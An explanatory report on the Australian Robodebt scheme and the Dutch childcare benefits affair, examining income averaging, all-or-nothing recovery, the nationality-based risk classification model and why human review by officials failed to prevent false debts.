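# Caseload pressure and rubber-stamping in public-sector algorithmic scandals: Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits affair and similar cases

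## Two benefit scandals and the officials inside them

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and used an unlawful calculation from tax records to reclaim money from people who had received welfare payments. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the benefits office treated parents as fraudsters, often over small mistakes, and ordered them to repay large sums. Computers did part of the work in both countries, but officials stood, at least formally, between the computer's output and the people who received the demands. Much of the argument since has been about why those officials did not stop more of the demands.

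One Robodebt official testified to Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission in March 2023 under the name Craig Simpson, and the commission holds his signed statement as an exhibit. From May to December 2015 he was a compliance officer, reviewing mismatches between the income welfare recipients had reported and the income on file at the tax office. The cases reached him with an income already calculated, and he and some colleagues noticed early that the calculation rested on invalid assumptions. The department had planned 866,857 reviews, so there was a queue of cases waiting. A spreadsheet in the office ranked the officers by calls made and debts raised. When they objected, he said, managers told them that their job was to carry out policy, not to question it. This is one man's account of a few months in the scheme's first year, before the online system existed, but it covers most of the issues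 in the later dispute.

Simpson's queue was an example of caseload pressure, which means having more cases to finish than an official has time to examine properly. A manager can increase this pressure with a volume target, a required number of finished cases per worker, team or year. A government can increase it less directly with a savings target, a promised sum that a compliance programme must recover for the budget. Simpson's managers asked him to show institutional deference, which means accepting an output or an instruction because another part of the institution has presumably checked it.

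Rubber-stamping is approving an automated output without a check that could have changed it. An officer who reads every page of a file but has no power to change the amount is therefore rubber-stamping. Researchers often look for rubber-stamping by measuring the override rate, the share of automated outputs that officials change or reject, though a low rate may also mean that the outputs were good.

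### How the two affairs unfolded

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) had compared its records with the tax office's for years before it ran Robodebt. Catherine Holmes, the judge who led the Royal Commission, describes the earlier process in an overview reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Each year, staff selected about 20,000 files with the largest and most suspicious discrepancies. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't resolve the discrepancy, required the employer to supply exact pay details. DHS could raise a debt only after these checks. Tenille Collins, a former DHS director, testified that the department had also used averaging before Robodebt, but with more employer checks before it sent any notice, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt rushed, royal commission hears*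 (2023).

In February 2015 DHS officials presented a cheaper design to two ministers, and the government adopted it in the May budget. The package was supposed to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years, mostly from this measure. DHS would take the yearly pay that employers had reported to the tax office and ask the recipient to explain any mismatch. If the recipient had no good explanation, DHS would calculate the debt by income averaging, which divides a person's annual income evenly across fortnights and treats the result as what the person earned in each. The Department of Social Services (DSS), which owned the policy, had advised that this would need a change in the law, but the government did not make one.

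The Australian Public Service Commission (APSC), which polices conduct in the federal bureaucracy, dates the scheme from July 2015 to November 2019 and counts four versions of it, the first of them manual. The online version opened fully in September 2016, and DHS went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its officers used to review in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those in the online process. Newspapers had by then been reporting for weeks on demonstrably wrong debts, families who received a demand at Christmas and a young man's suicide. Holmes judged that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point, but it ran for almost three more years.

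Litigation ended the scheme. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged data, and shortly afterwards it settled *Amato*, in which the Federal Court declared that such data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. The government announced refunds in May 2020 and settled a class action that November. The claimants' lawyers appealed in September 2024, after the Royal Commission found new evidence. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further 475 million dollars in compensation, on top of about 112 million that group members had received in 2022, according to *New robodebt class action settlement* by Services Australia, the agency that replaced DHS. The judge, Beach (2026), put the words "fiasco in public administration" at the top of his decision in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

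A harsh benefits law contributed to the Dutch affair as much as software did. The benefits office used a risk classification model to score benefit applications and choose which ones officials would check. It also reclaimed a whole year's childcare benefit over a small error or shortfall, a practice known as all-or-nothing recovery that could ruin a family. Michiel van Nispen, the member of parliament who chaired the later of two inquiries, described letters that gave people a short time to pay back 125,000 euros. His remarks are in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*.

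The Dutch affair also has no single starting date. In *Blind voor mens en recht* (roughly, "blind to people and the law", 2024), Van Nispen's committee of the Dutch House of Representatives traced some of the errors in the legislation back almost two decades and concluded that the legislature had still not repaired them. A first parliamentary committee had set out the facts of the childcare affair in 2020. In February 2021 the House voted for a wider inquiry into how the state fights fraud, and that inquiry reported on 26 February 2024.

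### What the Robodebt figures count

Published totals for Robodebt range from 381,000 people to 866,857 record mismatches, and most are compatible because they count different things. The largest comes from the original plan and covers three financial years, with each mismatch a possible overpayment but not yet a debt. The class action had roughly 648,000 members, who had received automated notices telling them to repay, according to *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient* (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021).

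In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judge who approved the first settlement found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts against about 433,000 people and had recovered money from about 381,000 of them. The first figure is about a third lower than the class total of 648,000, which is consistent with a remark by Williams and colleagues that almost one-third of the members received nothing from that settlement. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a looser figure of "more than 500,000 victims", which matches none of these counts.

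According to the court, the government unlawfully asserted at least 1.763 billion dollars in debts and recovered about 751 million. Holmes gives 746 million in refunds and 1.751 billion in debts written off. The written-off amount almost certainly includes debts that people had already paid, because her two figures together far exceed the court's total for everything asserted. The news agency AAP, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, puts the whole cost to the government at more than 2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the written-off debts, the 2022 payments and the 548.5 million dollars that AAP gives for the 2026 settlement, including its costs.

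The department sent demands to 433,000 people. That number matters to the question of what officials checked, because an official could, in principle, have refused to send each demand.

### From data to debt collector

Cases in both countries followed much the same path, from data to an automated output, an official, an internal review, an outside review and debt collection. In Australia, the data were employers' yearly pay returns, compared with what recipients had declared each fortnight. In the Netherlands, the data were benefit applications, and government agencies also shared a great deal of personal information with one another.

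Robodebt produced a sum of money that was ready to claim, so an Australian officer could approve a false amount. The Dutch model produced a score, and an official still had to decide what, if anything, was wrong with the application. That official was more likely to start with a suspicion than with a false amount.

DHS meant the official's part to shrink. Holmes found that the predicted savings depended on taking people out of the process, and that DHS staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that recipients would have to respond online. Someone who disputed a debt could still reach an authorised review officer inside the department. Luke Baker held that job from 2014 to 2017. He told the Commission that he could find "no rationale" for the debts, that the explanation the debt team used to supply was missing, and that staff had no training in how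 to review an averaged decision; InDaily's *Centrelink staffer and client last two witnesses at robodebt royal commission* (2023) reports his evidence. (Centrelink is the arm of the department that pays benefits.)

Outside the department, a recipient could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could set a debt aside, or complain to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration. So many people complained that the Ombudsman opened his own investigation on 10 January 2017 (Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2023). Dutch parents could go to the administrative courts, but Van Nispen's committee concluded that those courts knew how devastating the results were and still failed to protect people.

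In Robodebt, debt collection often came before any review, although on paper it was the last step. DHS deducted money from current benefits, took tax refunds and used private collectors, and many people first heard of their debt from a collector. A review took place only if the person with the debt requested one, and the notice did not explain how DHS had calculated the amount.

### Where the human check failed

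In a large share of Robodebt cases, no official checked the debt. The 2015 pilots had shown that only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact after a letter. DHS had old addresses for many of the rest, and when they did not answer, the online system averaged their income and raised the debt by default. Because these cases did not reach a compliance officer, "rubber-stamping" is the wrong word for what happened, and giving officers more time per case would not have helped these people.

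Baker, by contrast, had a mandate to find mistakes and did look for them, but he lacked the information to find them. Caseload pressure does direct harm in this situation, because an officer with a few minutes per file cannot go looking for a missing explanation. But a smaller caseload would not have provided the reasons and training that Baker complained were missing.

The department also ignored checks that worked. Several tribunal members set debts aside on the ground that averaging alone could not prove what anyone had earned. DHS corrected each case without appealing and went on averaging for everyone else. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Staff who raised the alarm were told "over and over" that the system was working as intended, according to Bannister in *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*. In effect, they were told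 to defer to the institution and carry on because someone else had checked.

The cases are not always easy to tell apart. One Centrelink worker, in an anonymous submission that Riotact (2023) quoted, described burning out from daily calls with people in debt and wrote, "I stopped questioning decisions that I knew were wrong." This worker knew enough to object and blamed exhaustion for not doing so. In the department's statistics, the worker would look the same as an official who had never noticed a problem, which is a reason to be careful about inferring what officials believed from approval counts.

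### What each inquiry could decide

A royal commission is an independent public inquiry that can gather documents, compel witnesses and hold public hearings, as Services Australia explains to its own staff. It finds facts, makes recommendations and refers people to other authorities, but it cannot punish anyone. The Robodebt commission began in August 2022, heard 115 witnesses and delivered its findings on 7 July 2023. Its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) lists 57 recommendations, which the government was free to accept or reject. Commissioner Holmes put her referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter, which the public could not read for nearly two and a half years. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that Holmes proposed investigations by the federal police, the anti-corruption commission, a legal professional body, department heads and the Australian Public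 Service Commission.

The APSC could decide only whether public servants had breached their Code of Conduct. Holmes had referred only current government employees to it, since only they could face a sanction. Department heads and the responsible minister referred others, including former staff, bringing the total to 16. It was then unclear whether the inquiry had power over former department heads, so parliament amended the law in August 2024 to settle the question. The Code did not cover ministers, who are not public servants.

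The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) received six referrals and at first declined to investigate them. The Nightly's *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* quotes the NACC's statement that another inquiry would "not add value in the public interest". The NACC later reversed its decision and began investigating in April 2025. On 11 March 2026, it announced that two of the six people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, the investigation covered only particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018, all of which concerned dealings among senior officials, the Cabinet and the Ombudsman. The NACC referred neither person to prosecutors because key admissions made to it are not admissible in a criminal court. The Royal Commission's evidence remains the main official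 source on compliance officers' working conditions.

In the Netherlands, members of parliament did this work. The 2020 committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), established what had happened to the parents but did not settle how it could have happened. Van Nispen's committee took up that question using the Dutch parliament's strongest instrument, which required witnesses, including ministers, to appear and answer under oath, at the risk of prosecution for perjury. The committee held 40 public hearings in the autumn of 2023, lost five of its eight members around the November election, and finished with three. It could assign responsibility to institutions and recommend new laws, but it could not cancel debts or convict officials. It also had to judge parliament itself, and it concluded that members of parliament had helped bring about the tough fraud policy.

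## How Robodebt calculated debts and what was left to officials

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Someone who loses a job halfway through the year can receive the full payment from then on, however much they earned before. But the tax office normally holds only a yearly total from each employer. Robodebt calculated debts as if people had earned the same amount every fortnight, which caused most of its false debts.

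### From a yearly total to a debt notice

For each financial year, DHS sent the tax office a file of everyone who had received a payment, and the tax office sent back what employers had reported paying them. Glenn (2017), then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes the next steps in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*. DHS removed trivial mismatches, such as a company name with "Pty Ltd" missing, and compared the employers' total for the year with the total the recipient had declared. It then ranked the gaps by size and by how long the person had been on benefits. About 300,000 gaps a year looked like probable overpayments, though nobody had yet looked at income fortnight by fortnight.

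DHS then averaged the annual income and compared the result with what the recipient had reported for each fortnight. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that where the average was higher and the recipient could not rebut it, DHS demanded repayment of the part of the benefit that the supposed extra income would have cancelled. In practice, DHS spread the income over the dates the employer had given, so each fortnight was assigned exactly one twenty-sixth of the total only if those dates covered the whole financial year.

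In the first online version, people could get an averaged debt whether or not they answered the letter. If a recipient filled in some fortnights and left others blank, the software spread the rest of the income over the blanks. It also averaged the income when a recipient agreed with the annual figure, which the letter's request to "confirm" their income encouraged people to do. Mr S, a casual security guard whose complaint Glenn investigated, agreed online because the figure was the right total for the year. DHS then asked him for $3,777.43, but reduced the debt to zero when he later gave more detail about his earnings.

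The software also added a 10 per cent "recovery fee" if the recipient had not replied, or had replied that no personal factors had affected their ability to declare income correctly. The law exempted anyone with a reasonable excuse, but a person who had never seen the letter was unlikely to offer one.

### A worked example

Suppose someone earns $1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits with no earnings. They report all of this correctly. Their employer tells the tax office that it paid them $20,800 and gives the whole financial year as the period of employment. Dividing $20,800 by 26 fortnights gives $800, so they appear to have earned $800 in each fortnight for which they reported no earnings.

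The size of the false debt depends on how quickly the benefit falls as income rises. This example assumes that the first 104 dollars of fortnightly income don't affect the benefit, that each dollar from 104 to 254 reduces it by 50 cents, and that each dollar above 254 reduces it by 60 cents. At an income of 800 dollars, the benefit falls by 75 dollars for the middle band (150 × 0.50) and 327.60 for the top band (546 × 0.60), a total of 402.60. Over 13 fortnights on benefits, that comes to a calculated overpayment of 5,233.80 dollars, although the person owes nothing. The recovery fee would bring the demand to 5,757.18 dollars.

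The error in this example comes from the dates the employer reported. If the employer had reported the six months actually worked, the same calculation would have put 1,600 dollars in each working fortnight and nothing in the others, and no debt would have appeared. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Glenn mentions a student who works two weeks in each holiday and whose employer reports one unbroken job.

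Another of his complainants, Ms H, was in almost the same position as the person in the example. She left a job in November 2010, moved away, claimed benefits and told Centrelink that she had stopped working. The tax record showed her in the job for the whole financial year, so the software spread her pay evenly across all of it, and she received a demand for $5,874.53. DHS eventually reduced the debt to zero as well.

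Accurate dates would not have helped Mr S, whose pay changed with his shifts. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the Royal Commission, pointed out in The Conversation that even a correct tax record does not match students' circumstances well, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

Averaging could also miss a real overpayment. Under the same assumed rates, someone who stays on benefits all year, earns 200 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and declares none of it is overpaid by 48 dollars in each of those fortnights, or 624 dollars in total. But their average income over the year is 100 dollars a fortnight, which is below the point where the benefit starts to fall, so averaging finds no debt. Glenn accepted that averaging had worked in some people's favour. He asked DHS how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, and DHS replied that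 it had not modelled this.

That leaves individual cases as the main evidence on the size of the errors. Six complainants in Glenn's report, including Ms H and Mr S, initially faced demands totalling about 20,600 dollars, which reassessment reduced to about 1,700. People with badly wrong debts are more likely to complain, so this ratio can't be generalised to the whole scheme, but the cases show how far an averaged debt could be from the real one.

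### What an official could do in each version

Before July 2015, officers worked from the fortnightly pay details that recipients or employers supplied. DHS told Glenn that it had used averaging since the early 1980s. That may well be true, but its guidelines before July 2015 allowed averaging only "if every possible means of obtaining the actual income information has been attempted". They also warned that an average could be wrong for anyone who had worked for part of the year or whose income had varied a lot.

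The first version of Robodebt proper, which DHS called the manual intervention process, began on 1 July 2015. Officers still handled the cases, but they no longer made enquiries with employers, so recipients had to find the evidence themselves. DHS selected 100,000 cases and sent each recipient a letter asking them to phone the compliance team within 21 days. If the recipient phoned, an officer could explain what was needed, enter better figures, and stop the debt if the recipient's explanation was good enough. If the recipient did not phone, or could not account for all the income, the procedure was for the officer to calculate the debt by averaging, even if there were no payslips.

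Craig Simpson worked on this version. In a pilot the same year, DHS had tested calculating the debt before the officer spoke to the recipient, which fits his account that cases reached him with an income already worked out.

In the second version, the Online Compliance Intervention of 2016, software took over the officer's work of sending letters, collecting answers, averaging income where answers were missing and issuing debt notices. Recipients still had to find the evidence. In Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a Senate committee said the department had largely outsourced the checking to recipients, which significantly affected the accuracy of the debt information it then gave them. According to The New Daily (2022), Karen Harfield, the DHS general manager for customer compliance, testified that she knew by around September 2016 that averaging was affecting more recipients than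 intended.

The Royal Commission found that this version involved "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" (p. 477 of its report, quoted in Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*). Officials did have some work before and after those steps. When a recipient entered figures outside certain tolerances, the software marked an "error" and passed the case to a compliance officer, who might ask for payslips. If the recipient could not produce them and the figures still looked unreasonable, the tax office's figure prevailed. An officer could therefore reject a recipient's correction before the notice went out, but nobody routinely examined the department's own figure. After the notice, a recipient could ask for a reassessment, and an officer could then reduce or cancel the debt.

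DHS paused the online process in January 2017 and replaced it the next month with a third version, Employment Income Confirmation, which gave officials more to do. A compliance officer now took over whenever the recipient disputed any part of the assessment, had certain unusual kinds of income, or lacked both payslips and bank statements. DHS sent the first letters by registered post and tried to phone people who had still not completed the process after a second reminder. If the recipient had answered, an official could stop or change a debt before DHS sent the notice. For people who did not answer, the written procedure kept the old default. DHS would update their records with the tax office's information after the due date on the reminder, according to a departmental document on this version published by the freedom-of-information website Right to Know. The Public Service Commissioner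 later found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran DHS, had caused averaging to resume, according to The New Daily (2024).

The fourth version, Check and Update Past Income, applied to letters sent from 1 October 2018. The Ombudsman's report *Centrelink’s Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System* (Manthorpe, 2019) describes new guidance for staff on using the department's legal powers to obtain information for recipients who needed help, which the Ombudsman's office had recommended in 2017. Officials could therefore once again obtain some of the evidence, more than three years after DHS had told them to stop. Where evidence was still missing, DHS kept using averages until November 2019.

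By this stage, DHS had brought in large numbers of short-term and labour-hire staff to deal with enquiries because the online system had worked so badly, according to Commissioner Holmes's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times.

### Why an average could not prove a debt

Under the Social Security Act, a person's entitlement in a fortnight depends on the income they earned, derived or received in that fortnight, and they owe a debt if they received more than that entitlement. To prove the debt, the department therefore needs evidence of income in particular fortnights, which an annual total does not provide. Someone with an annual income of 20,800 dollars might have earned 800 dollars every fortnight, or 1,600 dollars a fortnight for six months and nothing for the other six. Many patterns of income give the same total, and only some of them would involve an overpayment to a person on benefits.

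An average is reliable for someone whose wage was steady over exactly the period in question, but the department needs evidence that it was steady. Robodebt instead required recipients to disprove the average, and DHS treated it as true if they did not. Proof was often hard to find. Many of the debts concerned work done up to five years earlier, and at the scheme's start DHS's own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some of the employers had since closed. DHS had legal powers to get payroll records from the others, but recipients did not.

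Glenn concluded in his April 2017 report that the online system's debts were accurate, given the information DHS had when it made each decision. That was fair as a statement about arithmetic, but it missed the problem that DHS had chosen to have less information. In a later paper, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office came closer to this problem by identifying a shift in the quality of information on which the department was prepared to make decisions. In 2014, DSS's own lawyers had warned about averaging.

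Two court cases brought by recipients forced the government to confront whether averaging was lawful. In the first, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised DHS in March 2019 that no statute allowed it to treat an average as proof of a debt when the person's income had been uneven. DHS recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end the case, but it also asked for advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers. He advised in September that averaged tax data could not establish that a debt existed or how large it was. The department would need further evidence that the person had earned a consistent fortnightly income over exactly the periods the employer had declared.

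In the second case, *Amato*, the Federal Court set out that view in a declaratory order that accompanied the settlement. According to a later report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the averaged data did not establish a debt under sections 1222A(a) and 1223(1) of the Social Security Act. Because the government settled, it never had to defend averaging at a trial.

Parliament has since changed the law for a different practice with a similar name, "income apportionment". Services Australia's *Information about income apportionment* explains that the department divided a person's employment income across two or more Centrelink reporting periods to work out how their actual earnings affected each payment. This practice also turned out to have a legal problem. An Act published by the Federal Register of Legislation (2025) retrospectively validates apportionment for income earned between July 1991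 and December 2020, but it expressly does not validate Robodebt's averaging. Holmes had pointed out that making averaging lawful in 2015 would have required a similar retrospective change to the terms on which people had already received their benefits. She thought this would certainly have met opposition in parliament and from the public.

### Whether human review would have been enough

People often conclude from Robodebt that automated decisions need a "human in the loop", an official who reviews each output before it takes effect. Murray and colleagues attribute much of the harm to the removal of human oversight, which they argue cost savings cannot justify. They also say that the method was illegal from the start, and it matters which of these two faults caused the harm.

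The manual version is the closest thing to a test because it combined officers with averaging. The officers could help people who phoned, but for everyone else they followed the instruction to average and produced by hand the kind of debt that the software later produced automatically. Even an official who applied that instruction perfectly would have sent a demand to the person in the worked example if that person had moved house and missed the letter.

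Staff also ran the 2015 pilot by hand, and its results are not much more encouraging. About 70 per cent of the reviews ended in a debt, averaging 2,546 dollars. Half of the people who made contact accepted the tax office's figures, and DHS noted that appeals were below the normal rate. But Mr S had also accepted the tax office's figure, so acceptance is weak evidence that a debt was right. By the time DHS wrote up the pilot, its reviewers had finished only eight appeals. They had varied the debt in five and set it aside in two, mostly because of slight miscalculations. Eight appeals are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they don't suggest that the debts were reliable.

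About 20 per cent of the people DHS contacted turned out to have no debt. Glenn found it reassuring that this figure was much the same under the old process, with employer checks, and under the online one. That does not show that the debts of the other 80 per cent were equally sound. Under the old process, an officer had normally seen fortnightly pay details before raising a debt, while the 80 per cent in the online process included people who had never replied.

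Human review also failed in some cases where an official did look at the file. After Ms H asked for a reassessment, she uploaded bank statements and an employment contract. A compliance officer decided that she had worked for the employer all year, and DHS later accepted that this was a mistake. By her account, an officer told her three weeks after the decision that nothing could be done without payslips and a separation certificate. When she asked whether Centrelink could contact the employer, the officer said that was her responsibility. Another officer under the same rules probably could not have helped her much.

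Human review is still worthwhile when the official has evidence to check. Ms D, who had worked casually for three employers, could not work out how to enter her fortnightly pay online and received a demand for $2,203.24. Once a DHS specialist had her payslips, the debt fell to $332.21. Officers in the old process could also catch mistakes that the software missed, such as counting a job twice because the recipient had written "Maccas" and the tax office had the company's proper name. A quick search of the business register or a phone call would show that both names referred to the same employer.

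If DHS had kept an officer on every case, the slower pace would also have limited the harm. It would probably have sent out far fewer false debts, even if the officers had averaged income as instructed. DHS took on 100,000 cases in a year under the manual version, but planned about 783,000 for 2016–17 with the software. At the earlier rate of roughly 20,000 full reviews a year, the 866,857 reviews in the original plan would have taken more than 43 years.

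To stop wrong debts from income averaging altogether, the department needed to require evidence of what a person earned in the fortnights concerned before raising a debt. Software could have applied that rule by not calculating a debt when fortnightly earnings were missing. Officials could have applied it too, but they would have needed permission to reject an average and time to write to employers. Glenn's list of the scheme's main efficiencies begins with the decision to stop asking employers, so restoring that step would have removed a large part of the expected savings.

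## How the Dutch benefits office selected families and what was left to officials

Many Dutch parents had something wrong with their papers, such as a missing signature or a childcare bill they had not quite paid in full, whereas Robodebt calculated debts for many people who owed nothing. The Dutch official who examined the papers had more power over the outcome than Robodebt's compliance officers, but did not know why the computer had selected the family.

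### Paying first and checking later

The Netherlands introduced its childcare benefit in 2005 for parents who work or study. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the state covers up to 96 per cent of the bill for low-income families and about a third for high-income families. Parents pay the rest, known as the personal contribution. About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to a July 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (roughly, "the processing of childcare benefit applicants' nationality").

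The benefits office, a division of the tax administration, has to pay within eight weeks of an application, before it can check the claim. Parents often apply for costs they have not yet incurred, so the office pays based on their own estimates. It later calculates the actual entitlement and reclaims any excess. Parents whose income rises or whose childcare hours fall therefore have to report the change or build up a debt.

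The office knew early on that people were not reporting changes at the right moment. One of its managers noted this in June 2009 and blamed complicated rules that people did not know. The inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives found that the office had also deliberately put prompt payment ahead of checking whether payments were right from 2005 to 2010.

A new computer system, in use from December 2011, allowed the benefits office to check applications before paying. The system calculates the benefit from what the applicant enters and drafts an award, and once a month it turns the waiting drafts into formal decisions. Officials look only at the drafts that a selection method has picked out. The office's director told the data protection authority that the risk classification model was meant to catch mistakes at this stage and spare parents large repayments after the end of the year.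 That aim was reasonable, because an early check could have prevented a large repayment for a parent who had overestimated their childcare hours.

### How a small shortfall became a year's debt

Suppose a low-income family has a childcare bill of 20,000 euros for the year. At the 96 per cent rate, the benefit is 19,200 euros and the personal contribution is 800. The family passes the whole benefit on to the childcare centre but can pay only 600 of the 800 euros, so the centre receives 19,800.

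The office could have recalculated the benefit on the costs actually paid. The family would then have been entitled to 96 per cent of 19,800 euros, which is 19,008, and would have owed 192. Under all-or-nothing recovery, it owed the whole 19,200, a hundred times as much, because of a shortfall of 200 euros. The family had already paid that money to the centre.

A high-income family with the same bill would have received 6,660 euros at the 33.3 per cent rate, and would have had to repay all of it if it had also fallen 200 euros short. The poorer family therefore faced almost three times the debt for the same mistake, because its lower income had entitled it to a larger benefit. Amnesty International describes this pattern among the parents affected and adds that a missing signature on the childcare contract could also lead to full repayment. The office could also stop all future payments.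 The administrative courts long accepted full recovery.

Some parents could have repaid in instalments, but the office refused this to anyone it had marked for deliberate intent or gross negligence. According to Amnesty, the office applied this label by default to parents it had already labelled as fraudsters if they had received more than 10,000 euros in benefit in a year or had to repay more than 3,000 euros in total. The parent in the example would be over both thresholds.

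Both thresholds were based on the amount of money involved and ignored what the parent had intended. A family with several children in day care for 32 hours a week could easily exceed 10,000 euros. All-or-nothing recovery also made the repayment large, and the office then treated a large repayment as a sign of bad faith without checking whether there had been any. According to Amnesty, the office used the 3,000-euro threshold only to get through thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. Caseload pressure here had much the same effect as rubber-stamping, except that the officials were applying a rule of thumb that did not come from a computer.

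### The risk classification model

For some years before it had the model, the office had been looking for ways to pick out suspicious applications. One method, which staff called "high benefit, high risk", flagged anyone whose benefits exceeded 20,000 euros a year. Because large childcare benefits mostly go to people with low incomes and a lot of childcare, the rule selected the poorest parents. The office had borrowed it from the tax administration's checks on sales tax, where large refunds may well be sensible to check.

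In July 2010 an official proposed refining this selection with a points system. The memo's example gave an applicant 10 points for a foreign nationality, 30 for a Nigerian or Dominican one, 5 for being a single parent and 10 for living in a risky postcode. It subtracted 50 points for having assets. The inquiry report presents these scores only as an illustration of a possible model, but they give an idea of what some staff thought a fraudster looked like.

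The risk classification model came from a plan to hire outside help. The office invited three consultancies to present ideas in 2012 and chose Deloitte, and on 16 April 2013 its managers decided to develop Deloitte's approach as a pilot. Five days later, a television programme reported on a criminal group that had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. Under political and media pressure, senior officials decided on 25 April to speed up the work. Staff developed, tested and launched the model between 27 and 30 April, the weekend of the king's inauguration.

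Paul Veringmeier, who led the team responsible, testified that the team had written no functional design and had not assessed the effects on data protection. Experienced colleagues had proposed the indicators based on what they had seen at work. Van Nispen's committee found that nobody had tested whether those indicators were valid or reliable.

The data protection authority used documents and interviews to reconstruct how the model worked. The office trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications, which produced a scorecard that assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. Each month the model used the scorecard to give every new application and every change to an existing award a risk score between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled the incorrect examples, the higher its score.

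An employee told the authority that the 100 applications with the highest scores then went to officials. The office's account was slightly different. It said officials in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8 and, if there were too few, made up the number with the highest-scoring applications below that. Either way, the model was mainly a way to ration staff time, since the office could check only a small share of applications by hand and the ranking determined which ones.

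One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. On the scorecard for May 2018 it was worth either 8 points or minus 1. The director said that not being Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high score on its own. The model did not use second nationalities or distinguish between foreign nationalities. The tax administration said it had used the indicator since 2013, and the authority could confirm its use from documents for March 2016 to October 2018. The office then dropped the indicator because retraining the model had shown that it no longer improved predictions.

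A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, so the office had a legitimate reason to know people's nationality. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence and used nationality only as a sign that something might be wrong. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that this use was unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior minister responsible, reminded parliament that she had accepted those conclusions. Yet in August 2021 the government was still arguing to Amnesty that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty reasonably rejected this, since asking whether someone is a Dutch citizen is asking about their nationality.

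Removing that indicator would not have solved the problem. According to Van Nispen's committee, the model also used the age of an applicant's citizen service number, which could stand in for a migration background because a number issued well after birth suggests that the person immigrated. The model also used income and single parenthood as indicators.

The officials' own judgments could reinforce these patterns. Over time, the office added training examples, including applications that the model had selected and officials had judged. If an official marked an application as incorrect because of a small unpaid contribution, the model would be more likely to select similar families later. The committee describes a feedback loop in which the same groups were repeatedly selected for checks. It is hard to say how strong the loop was, partly because the office did not always retrain the model.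 Deloitte warned in 2016 that retraining was irregular and that staff did not understand the scores well, even as they used them for more purposes.

### Group investigations without a score

Families could also come under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used. In 2013 the tax administration set up a joint team called the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) to find "facilitators", people who organised benefit or tax fraud for others. The benefits office thought that childcare organisations often acted as facilitators, so most of the team's childcare investigations started with an agency.

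A case began with a tip from the police, the municipal health service or another part of the tax administration. It might concern a childminder whose recorded hours were inconsistent, incomplete contracts, or several people's accounts being opened in quick succession from one internet address. Some of these are fairly good reasons to investigate an agency, but they are much weaker evidence about an individual parent who uses it.

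Staff then listed the parents connected with the tip and requested data on all of them, including income, bank accounts, date of immigration and up to two nationalities. From 2014 they summarised the results in an internal document known as a quick-scan, which often included a table of the parents' nationalities. Officials discussed it at a fortnightly meeting and decided what to do next, for example whether to request contracts. They had no fixed policy and relied mostly on their own expertise and experience. The data protection authority read the minutes from March 2018 to April 2019 and found no sign that nationality had influenced these decisions. Nobody had kept minutes before 2018, so the finding does not cover earlier years.

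Two cases from 2014 went further and started from nationality alone. In the first, tax officials had found false deductions for charitable gifts in the returns of 120 to 150 people, filed from an internet address linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam. They suspected someone was exploiting these people. In response, the benefits office retrieved data on every benefit applicant with Ghanaian nationality, including 6,047 who had applied for childcare benefit. In a quick scan, the office found no clear link with nationality and thought location was a likelier explanation. The tax administration said it had not investigated the Ghanaian applicants further, but the authority could not verify this.

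In the other case, two citizen service numbers from an old fraud case had become active again. The office retrieved data on all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit in the second half of 2013. It considered 246 of them risky and decided to send them a special letter. An official with access to the database could request a spreadsheet of everyone of a given nationality, so neither search needed a learning algorithm.

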